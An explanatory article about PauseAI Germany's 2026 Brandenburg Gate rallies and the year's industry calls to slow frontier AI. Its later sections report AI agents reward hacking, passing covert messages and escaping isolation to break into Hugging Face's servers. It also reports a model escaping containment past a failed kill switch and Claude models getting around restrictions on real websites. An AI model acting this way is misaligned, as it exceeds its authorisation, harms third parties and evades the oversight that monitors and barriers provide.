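# PauseAI Germany's Berlin protests and its call for a pause on new AI models

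## Who are PauseAI Germany, and what do they fear?

PauseAI Germany, a campaign group co-led by Benjamin Schmidt, held two rallies at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin in autumn 2026 to call for a pause on new AI models. The organisers counted about 30 people at the first, in mid-September, and about 90 at the second, on Sunday 1 November, the day before the German government's digital summit opened. In a press release that Sunday, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (PauseAI Deutschland, 2026), the group called on the German government to work for an international agreement that halts the development of the most powerful AI systems until people can guarantee safety and democratic control.

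PauseAI Germany uses "pause" to mean stopping the development of AI systems above some level of capability until certain conditions are met. People could keep using existing systems, including today's chatbots.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing a computer program and explaining a tax form. A chess program does not count, however well it plays. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that spring but has long since stopped being one.

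Companies produce these models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months processing data and adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model until it predicts the data well. OpenAI carried out the training run for GPT-4 before releasing it, so people who put questions to GPT-4 are using the finished product. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the international PauseAI network, told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024) that the pause would stop training runs for the largest new models but leave models already in use legal.

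Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Greenberg's hypothetical example was a company that runs a million copies of Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, on any problem it likes at a thousand times the speed of a human mind.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Complete loss of control is also hypothetical, but smaller incidents have pointed towards it. Spektrum's *Über 1000 Experten fordern KI-Bremsmechanismus* reports that in summer 2026 an AI carried out a hacking attack on its own during a test that went wrong, which alarmed the technology industry. Schmidt commented on incidents at AI companies in *Nach Sicherheitsvorfällen* (2026), an early August news item from the German public radio station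 Deutschlandfunk. He said that the AI systems involved had not followed their instructions and that in future an AI might take control of entire servers. AI models run on servers, so an AI that controlled them would also have some control over whether it could be switched off.

### From seven people in Brussels to a network

Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had been reading about AI safety for several years, and he put his job on hold because, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI, the danger that it might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Earlier that spring, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on the largest AI systems. Meindertsma adopted the idea but wanted the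 pause to last as long as it takes to make AI safe.

The network's first public action was a seven-person protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak. The protesters talked to a journalist for half an hour, and Politico published an article whose headline, as Meindertsma remembered it, called them a "rag-tag group". He thought the description was fair. "We were not professional protesters," he told Clearer Thinking in April 2024. By then, his largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people, many of them software engineers.

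Larger protests in more places followed. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, volunteers protested in thirteen countries, including Germany, so there had been at least one protest in Germany before the Berlin rallies of 2026. Groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined the protests for the French AI summit in February 2025. That June, PauseAI held its largest protest up to then, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

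Maxime Fournes now runs the network from day to day as chief executive of PauseAI Global, the international organisation. Irina Tavera leads organising and Jonathan Moody leads communications. Meindertsma, who used to run the network, chairs the board of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation that serves as its legal body. The foundation was set up in February 2024, has charitable tax status and does not pay its three board members, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Funding comes from donations, grants and a merchandise shop, and some of it goes to volunteers as small grants for events or videos.

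The national branches have considerable freedom. Each is responsible for strategy in its own country and looks after the local groups there, and most have their own website and social media accounts. According to PauseAI's guide for volunteers, they typically also have their own legal entity, and their leaders meet regularly to coordinate. PauseAI US, led by executive director Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation that shares the name and the broad aim but runs its own campaigns, so its work in Washington doesn't show what PauseAI Germany does in Berlin.

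### The German branch

The best independent check on the size of PauseAI Germany is the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Organisations that regularly lobby members of parliament or the federal government must register and declare their staff and finances. They supply the figures themselves, but the legal duty to do so makes the register more reliable than a press release. PauseAI Germany joined on 28 January 2026 (number R007813) and last amended its entry, the Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), on 18 August.

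The group lists itself as a "Bürgerbewegung", a citizens' movement, which does not name a legal form such as the registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) that many German campaign groups choose. Its address is in Halle, Saxony-Anhalt. Its two authorised signatories are Schmidt and Simon Skade, both computer scientists by training. They lobby for the group with five others, including Simon Sperl, who leads on policy, and Markus Weiss, who handles the press. On 19 January 2026 the group had 101 members, all individuals, and the rally of 1 November drew nearly as many people.

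In its Lobbyregister entry, the group declared no spending on lobbying for 2025, no paid staff for it (0.00 full-time posts), no donations, no membership fees and no public grant above 10,000 euros. PauseAI Germany therefore entered 2026, its busiest year, as a volunteer group with no declared income. These figures are a limited guide to its current finances because they cover the year before it registered, and the Lobbyregister does not yet hold any for 2026. The group's website now asks for donations and has a shop.

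By November, PauseAI Deutschland had 15 local groups across the country. Its appeal for an AI safety agreement has signatures from 153 professors. The group also reports contact with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January. The Bundestag has 630 members, so 100 offices would be about one in six. Only the group gives this figure, and "contact" could mean anything from an exchange of emails to a long meeting. Still, the claim fits the group's description of its work in the register, which mainly lists letters to parliamentarians, comments on draft laws and replies to public consultations, and puts demonstrations under "other activities" with social media.

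### How Benjamin Schmidt came to it

Schmidt, who also goes by Ben, is 30. The Walsroder Zeitung's profile *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), from the week of the September rally, describes how he became an activist. He first thought about superintelligence ten or twelve years ago, as a computer science student, and it did not worry him much. He thought a machine cleverer than people was possible, but at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it.

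The assumption of 50 years was the first to fail. At the end of 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI reached a mass public, and programmers began to hand over parts of their work to it. Then, in about 2024, Schmidt spent time with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. It was relevant to his own work, since he was writing a doctorate in bioinformatics, which applies computing to biological data. A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists used to spend months in the laboratory working out a single protein's shape, whereas AlphaFold 3 predicts it from the chemical sequence.

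After AlphaFold 3, an intelligence beyond human control seemed near to Schmidt, who had previously expected it in the second half of the century. AlphaFold 3 itself is not a frontier model in the sense above, because it does only one kind of job, and it is not the kind of system that could escape human control.

His other assumption, that somebody else would take care of the problem, took longer to be disproved. He had expected changes on this scale to make people ask where they led, but few did, and the fear of a superior machine remained a niche concern. So he gave up the doctorate to work on the question full time.

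Schmidt explains the worry with Goethe's 1797 poem "Der Zauberlehrling" ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), which most Germans read at school. While a sorcerer is out, his apprentice uses a spell to make a broom fetch water for a bath. The tub fills and the house begins to flood, but the apprentice has forgotten the word that makes the broom stop. He splits it with an axe, and then two brooms carry water. In the Walsroder Zeitung, Schmidt draws the moral that nobody should release powers they cannot ultimately control.

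The text suits his purpose well. The broom has no malice and does exactly what the apprentice told it to do, and the harm comes from an order he can't take back. In Goethe's version, the sorcerer comes home in time and stops the broom with the right word. PauseAI's members think nobody yet knows how to stop a superintelligence.

### From the fear to the treaty

PauseAI's members want an international treaty because they believe that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control it, and that competition prevents any one company from stopping. They conclude that states must act together.

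The claim about the companies' aim rests partly on their leaders' public statements. On the weekend before the September rally, the heads of large AI companies warned of a superintelligence. Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, who earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes thrillers about it under the name Karl Olsberg, told the November rally that the real problem was human stupidity, such as racing to be first to build an AI that its maker can no longer control.

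Greenberg asked Meindertsma why this goal should alarm anyone more than electricity or the internet did, since those also led to thousands of further technologies. Meindertsma answered that people build new things using electricity or the internet, whereas an AI could itself discover whole new branches of technology, including ones that people now find hard to imagine.

The evidence that PauseAI's leaders cite for their concerns about controlling AI has changed over time. In 2024 Meindertsma relied on jailbreaks, in which a user words a prompt so that a model will break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a bomb. He said that virtually every large language model then on the market had been jailbroken, so developers had plainly failed to make their models keep to the limits they set. Two years later, on Deutschlandfunk, Schmidt raised incidents in which AI systems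 had themselves departed from their instructions, rather than being manipulated by a user. Meindertsma wanted AI that is "provably safe", with a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour, but he told Clearer Thinking that he had no idea how to build such a system and was not convinced that anyone could.

His concerns include an AI that pursues its own objective and that nobody can shut down, and AI that helps people make biological weapons or break into computers. Hackers prize "zero-days", flaws in a program that its makers have not yet discovered. In 2024 he estimated that one cost about 100,000 dollars. If an AI could find them for a few cents each, he argued, defenders would have it too, and most people would use it to repair things. But defenders need weeks, on average, to update the systems already in use, and in that time a few attackers could do enormous damage. PauseAI's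 case for a pause therefore covers people misusing an obedient AI as well as loss of control, although the German branch focuses mainly on control.

The group addresses its demand to governments because AI companies are competing with each other. Meindertsma called the current situation a "blind race". A company that stopped on its own would lose customers and investors to its rivals, and because they would continue, this would make AI very little safer. Likewise, if Germany alone forbade large training runs, companies could do them elsewhere. The group therefore asks the German government to start negotiations with other EU members and partners such as Britain, rather than to pause alone. Its entry in the Lobbyregister lists its goal as a ban under international law on developing superintelligence.

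Each premise shapes the demand. Someone who thought companies could restrain themselves would ask them for a voluntary promise, while someone who thought the problem of controlling AI was nearly solved would ask for more research money and patience.

Meindertsma argued against waiting until the danger is clearer, because democratic societies can end a pause whenever they choose but cannot take back a superhuman AI once it exists. When Greenberg suggested that companies would find this frustratingly vague, Meindertsma agreed that it was a bit vague. He said he did not know how to define the conditions for resuming development, but he thought that carrying on without a pause meant making the irreversible choice by default.

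## What happened at the Brandenburg Gate, and how much did the rallies grow?

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of large AI companies warned of superintelligence, and PauseAI Germany then demonstrated in Berlin. The Walsroder Zeitung reported the events in that order on Wednesday 16 September but did not name the day of the rally, which was probably the Monday or Tuesday, and the Wednesday at the latest. By that Monday, *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert comments from the Science Media Center Germany, was discussing the Anthropic chief's call for slower development, which is consistent with this timeline.

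The rally almost certainly fell on a working day. If PauseAI Germany called it in response to the warnings from the industry's leaders, people had at most four days' notice, and perhaps only one. But the newspaper's account establishes only that the warnings came before the rally. The group may have set the date weeks earlier, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

The organisers counted about 30 people. The Walsroder Zeitung ran Felix Huesmann's photograph of the rally under a headline about why worry over AI brings only a few people onto the streets. The headline is consistent with the organisers' count but doesn't confirm it, since it could also describe a crowd of 200.

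The newspaper described the demand as a slowdown of AI development, whereas in November the group asked for a pause. These requests differ because a company that slows down still reaches the same point later. PauseAI Germany probably did not harden its position in the seven weeks between. Its August entry in the Lobbyregister already called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and "slowdown" was the word in the news that week.

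### One of the first of its kind?

The Walsroder Zeitung also called the September event one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany. Whether that is accurate depends on how narrowly one defines "its kind".

PauseAI had already protested in Berlin about two years before the autumn of 2026. In a 2024 article about a 13 May demonstration outside the British technology ministry, the news site KarmActive listed Berlin among the cities where PauseAI had held protests, along with San Francisco, New York, Rome and Ottawa. It gave no date or attendance figure for Berlin. PauseAI volunteers organised protests in several countries, including Germany, that May before the Seoul summit, and the Berlin protest may have been one of them. KarmActive thought at the time that PauseAI did not have much momentum.

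Other groups had rallied in Berlin over AI earlier in 2026, for different reasons. On 7 June the campaign FairnessJetzt ("fairness now") held its fourth event of the year, a rally outside the Chancellery with the slogan "Your Work – Your Future – Your Decision!". It wanted stronger rights for workers and a citizens' assembly on AI, with randomly selected members whose recommendations would bind politicians. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Fair and safe AI in Germany* (2026), an account by a civil liberties group that took part, describes a crowd that included many media technicians, actors and voice actors. One voice actress said she was under pressure to sign an agreement letting Netflix train AI on her voice. According to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Fairness jetzt!* (2026), the campaign held another event, for "fair and safe AI", apparently on Saturday 31 October, the day before PauseAI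 Germany's second rally.

On Friday 6 November, activists rallied outside two data centre sites in Mariendorf, in the south of Berlin, as part of a day of action that included London, Amsterdam and Vienna. Turki (2026) reported in *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush*, for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the organisers described it as the first protest in Berlin against data centres and AI. They may well be right if they meant a protest against both at once, but not if they meant any protest about AI, because Berlin had already had one at least five days earlier.

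The Walsroder Zeitung's phrase is accurate if "of its kind" means a rally to slow down the most powerful AI because it might escape human control. Germany had seen few such rallies, though it had seen several about AI's effect on jobs. If those count too, the September rally is less novel. There is no sign of another PauseAI rally in Berlin between September and 1 November, or in the weeks since.

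### Sunday 1 November

The second rally took place on a Sunday afternoon on Pariser Platz, the square on the eastern side of the Brandenburg Gate. The organisers counted about 90 people. The rally included speeches and music, and the participants held up placards together in front of the Gate.

PauseAI Germany tied the rally's date to the federal government's Digital Summit, which ran on the Monday and Tuesday. In its press release, the group offered journalists six people to interview on those two days, including three of the rally's outside supporters and Sandra Schmidt, who co-leads its Berlin branch. The group seems to have aimed the rally at least as much at reporters covering the summit as at people crossing the square.

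Four people spoke, and nearly everything on record about what they argued comes from that press release, so the organisers chose the quotations.

Benjamin Schmidt told the crowd that the group was not against technology but for "a future in which humanity still has control". PauseAI Deutschland published only that sentence of his speech, and it does not contain the word "pause". The release attributes the demand for an internationally agreed pause to the group. Saying that Schmidt called for "a pause on new AI models" is fair shorthand, since he co-leads the group and was speaking at its rally, but the demand covers only the most powerful systems. A company could still release small new models, for instance to transcribe speech, under such an agreement.

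Schmidt's sentence also counters the suspicion that people who want to stop AI research dislike machines. The next speaker, Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, was well placed to make the same point. In 1998 he built what PauseAI Deutschland calls the first commercial German-language chatbot. A year later he founded an AI company, which the business magazine Wirtschaftswoche chose as its start-up of the year for 2000. He also writes novels as Karl Olsberg, and several of those about AI have been bestsellers.

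His line about human stupidity played on KI, the German abbreviation for AI. He blamed "MD", *menschliche Dummheit*, instead. The joke places the danger in the competition between AI developers rather than in the technology itself. An international agreement could restrain that competition even if the developers became no wiser.

Simon Sperl, the group's policy lead, addressed the government. He praised Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier for raising with Xi Jinping, on a visit to China a few days earlier, the question of whether people can control AI. He asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, to act on their own words through the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul. The choice of minister has some practical importance because treaties are negotiated by diplomats, not at digital policy summits.

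The fourth speaker was Alex McKenzie, an AI safety researcher who works in Berlin. PauseAI Deutschland named him in the release but did not quote him, so the public account does not include his argument.

### From 30 to 90

If the two organisers' counts are accurate, attendance tripled in about seven weeks. Neither rally seems to have a published police or press count.

Organisers have a motive to count generously, and their figures can be much higher than those of the police. On Monday 7 September, a week before PauseAI Germany's first rally at the Brandenburg Gate, people protested there against the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which had won a state election in Saxony-Anhalt the day before. Prothom Alo's *Far-right victory in Germany draws protesters in Berlin* gives a police estimate of about 5,000 people at seven in the evening, an hour after the start, and a figure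 of 14,000 from Campact, a campaign organisation that helped to call the protest. Some of the difference may come from timing, since a crowd can grow after the police have made their estimate. Even so, the two counts differed by a factor of 2.8, almost as much as PauseAI Germany's two rallies differed in size.

The comparison is limited because both sides have to estimate a crowd of thousands, while anyone can count 90 people and a second person can check the result from a photograph. PauseAI Deutschland put press photographs by Isabelle Schmitz online, which makes gross exaggeration of the November turnout risky. With a small crowd, the uncertainty is more about whom to include. Pariser Platz is full of tourists, some of whom stop to listen for five minutes, and the speakers, musicians and stewards make up a noticeable share of 90 people and a larger share of 30.

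A consistent bias in the counts would not affect the tripling either. If the organisers always overstated attendance by half, the true figures would be 20 and 60, still a threefold rise. A change of method would distort the comparison, such as counting everyone who came by in November but only those present at one moment in September. Rounding also adds a little doubt. If "about 30" could mean 25 to 35 and "about 90" could mean 85 to 95, attendance rose by a factor of between 2.4 and 3.8.

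The second rally was therefore probably considerably bigger. That doesn't necessarily mean the movement behind it had grown, because the two rallies differed in almost every respect that affects turnout. The September rally was on a working day, probably at short notice, while the November rally was on a Sunday, and its link to the summit suggests that the group had planned it for some time. The November programme also included a bestselling author, and some people may have come to hear him if PauseAI Germany advertised him beforehand.

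A weekend date makes it easier for PauseAI Germany's members, who live all over the country, to attend a rally in Berlin. A supporter in Munich or Cologne would need a day off work to stand at the Brandenburg Gate for an hour on a Tuesday, but only a train ticket on a Sunday. If each of the organization's 15 local groups had sent just four more people to Berlin in November than in September, that would account for all 60 extra participants without any new supporters. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published figures on where the participants came from.

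A protest called at short notice on a weekday can still draw a large crowd. The protest against the AfD took place on a Monday evening, one day after the election, and drew thousands by either count. But Campact could call on a very large number of people who were already alarmed, and opinion polls had given the organisers reason to expect the result. Turnout for a group with around a hundred members depends much more on whether those members are free.

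There are also reasons to think that some of the growth was real. Between the two rallies, people who had never thought about superintelligence could have heard the industry's own warnings, and PauseAI Germany had time to reply to anyone who got in touch as a result. The increase is clearer over a longer period. The largest protest that PauseAI's founder had held anywhere by April 2024 drew perhaps 20 people, and PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at a march with other organisations in London in February 2026. The turnout of 90 in Berlin is part of the network's longer growth, though it is weak evidence of growth in the seven weeks after mid-September.

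Two figures cannot show a trend. If attendance kept tripling every seven weeks, PauseAI Germany would draw 270 people shortly before Christmas and several hundred thousand by the following November, which nobody expects. The rise from 30 to 90 is equally compatible with attendance levelling off at 90 or falling back to 30.

### What would show real growth

In its November release, PauseAI Deutschland said it had grown markedly in recent months and now had 15 local groups. It did not cite the rallies as evidence of this growth, and it did not mention the September rally. Local groups are a better measure than attendance on a single afternoon because they have to keep meeting. Without a dated earlier figure, though, the number of groups doesn't show how fast the organization grew. The groups could also be very small. If membership had stayed at its January level, they would average fewer than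 seven members each.

The release's other large numbers are less useful here. The 153 professors signed an appeal the group launched ahead of the AI summit in New Delhi in February, so their signatures mostly reflect support at the start of the year. The figure of more than 100 Bundestag offices contacted since January is a running total, which can only go up.

Membership would be the most useful measure of growth, but the only published figure is still 101, from January. PauseAI Germany left it unchanged when it amended its Lobbyregister entry in August. The entry's first annual update, which is still to come, should provide a second figure under the same legal duty to report accurately. A rise to 300 would be strong evidence that the group had tripled, whatever the attendance at the Brandenburg Gate. If the figure were still close to 100, the Sunday date and the train ticket would look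 like the better explanation for the turnout.

The organisers could also ask people at the rallies whether they had come before. If 25 of the 30 people from September returned in November, the group would have kept nearly all its core and added 65 others. If only five returned, it would have attracted 85 new people but lost most of the original ones, which is a much less stable way to reach 90. Asking how far people had travelled would help distinguish new supporters in Berlin from existing supporters who came from elsewhere. A third rally on a Sunday, with similar notice and a similar programme, would allow a fair comparison with the November figure.

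## Why did calls to slow AI down multiply in 2026?

The warnings before PauseAI Germany's September rally came at the end of a summer in which people inside the leading AI companies had made increasingly strong calls for a slowdown. In June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to slow down. The companies and their staff gave two main reasons: AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and in July OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers during a test.

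### Anthropic's call in June

The first of these worries was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set it out on Thursday 4 June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They said it had not happened and might never happen, but could come before most institutions were ready for it.

Their evidence came mostly from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admitted that counting lines exaggerates the real gain. A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model is a better measure, because the task stays the same. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to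 make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive approach, and asked models what they would have tried instead. Another copy of Claude, judging the answers, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Humans still directed the research in June, so the case for worry was based on where the trend was heading.

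Favaro and Clark feared that the rare faults in today's models could build up as models train their successors, until people lose control. They wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They did not ask anyone, including Anthropic, to stop immediately. They argued that a company pausing alone would only change which company led. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, so a rival that secretly continued could take the lead.

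Some German readers got a stronger version of this from Die Zeit, where Sales Prado (2026) reported in *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Anthropic demands pause in development of artificial intelligence") that Anthropic supported a worldwide pause. The headline made the company sound closer to PauseAI than it was. Reporters asked OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral whether they would join the call, and none replied immediately, according to Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*.

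Anthropic had already overhauled its safety policy, defending the change as a practical response to political and competitive conditions. Fortune (2026) judged that the new version constrained the company much less. By 10 June its CEO, Amodei, was asking for outside constraints. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes an essay in which he complained that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly.

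### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that brought loss of control into the news began as a routine test. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. The fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, had no part in the test.

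The models were working as agents, meaning that many copies each pursued a task over many steps, running programs as they went. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another inside a shared OpenAI system. They then found a way onto the internet and searched for the answers.

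From 10 July, the search led them into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

No person had directed any of this. OpenAI blamed it partly on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and these agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93 per cent came from the 198 that nobody had solved. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They carried on because of a mistaken assumption that the scoring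 program would also check how they had got it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Schmidt's story of the enchanted broom fits this fairly well, since the agents kept pursuing a goal long after their makers would have wanted them to stop. It fits less well in that some agents, unlike the broom, produced reasoning that identified the hacking as unauthorised, and a few of those then dropped out.

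OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July the company publicly said its models were responsible. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

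There is little doubt that the break-in happened, although most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company at fault. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check it, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, so it had not completely lost control. But for at least eleven days its staff did not know, and so did not restrain them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

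### The employees' statement

On Tuesday 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

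The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted a neutral third party to make sure that everyone took part in any later slowdown.

Nolan links the statement to the Hugging Face incident, which had alarmed people inside the companies. The link is plausible, but the incident was probably not the only cause. The statement concerns AI systems that design their own successors, a subject Anthropic had already addressed in June, before the break-in. A week is also a short time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,200 names across rival companies. The preparations may well have begun earlier, and the incident may then have brought in more signatures and far more attention.

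Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the problem that the signatories wanted Washington to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. The companies in Meindertsma's "blind race" are in this position. The day after the statement appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

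### OpenAI stops for two weeks

OpenAI then slowed down on its own for a while. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts towards whatever scored well. The agents had first learned to exchange messages during this kind of training. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this type on hold, with no end date.

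The company's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems more thoroughly from the internet and to extend its monitoring. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff now have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

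Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Anthropic's models had also caused trouble. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* includes a headline about Anthropic's admission that Claude had hacked three companies. It also includes one about the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had found 19 instances of attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

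### Amodei's essay

Less than a month later, after a difficult week for the industry, Anthropic's position had changed. On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands what is at stake (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

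In his essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up. According to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), he had concluded over the previous few months that investing in prevention was not enough.

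In a passage quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Amodei started from the Hugging Face incident. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027. He said this could happen at the current rate of progress, but did not forecast that it would.

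Besides a slower pace, Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and seek some coordination with authoritarian governments. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, added that the US should block sales of the most advanced chips to China and pass a law letting the government stop unsafe models. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, which was a real concession but would not by itself slow AI development.

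The replies came within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," wrote Altman, who promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. "Dario is right," wrote Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops AI and sells Anthropic data centre capacity. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also posted that he agreed on the need for a slower pace, as Isaac reported. Some critics saw the essay as a bid for market position, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

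In June, five companies had given no immediate answer to a much milder proposal from Anthropic. That Saturday, the heads of Anthropic's main American rivals endorsed a stronger one. OpenAI had also committed as a company, in a policy paper from the same month, to argue for common international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

### A second escape and a second stop

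On 20 September, eight days after the essay and within a week of the first Berlin rally, another OpenAI model escaped containment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it off the internet during training. The company's kill switch also failed, according to the article's headline. The model gained only limited internet access, but OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its barriers.

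OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can also cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which looks like a response to the switch that failed.

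Anthropic followed with its own admission on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police filed it as spam, so it probably did not harm any investigation, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

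These later cases were much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they made it harder to treat the events of July as one company's bad luck. Two rival companies had now found that their models got around restrictions, and in several cases the developer learned of it late.

### Why these stops were not the pause that protesters want

Favaro and Clark wrote in a June essay that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI settled all three questions for itself in both August and late September, though someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that the pause had begun.

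The stops were also limited. The August stop applied to reinforcement learning on models OpenAI meant to release, while smaller-scale training continued. The September stop covered more of the company's work but lasted only eleven days. No other company had to stop at the same time. If OpenAI's rivals carried on as usual, the effect on the world's most advanced AI was at most a few weeks' delay to one company's models.

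OpenAI also had a different purpose from PauseAI Germany. It stopped to repair its barriers and then continue training more capable models behind them. A better filter or a faster kill switch would not meet PauseAI Germany's condition for ending a pause, because the group is concerned about future systems that might defeat any such barrier.

The hold on OpenAI's largest run in August came closest to what the protesters want. It had no fixed end, and OpenAI made it depend on more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI chose the condition and would judge whether its own model had met it.

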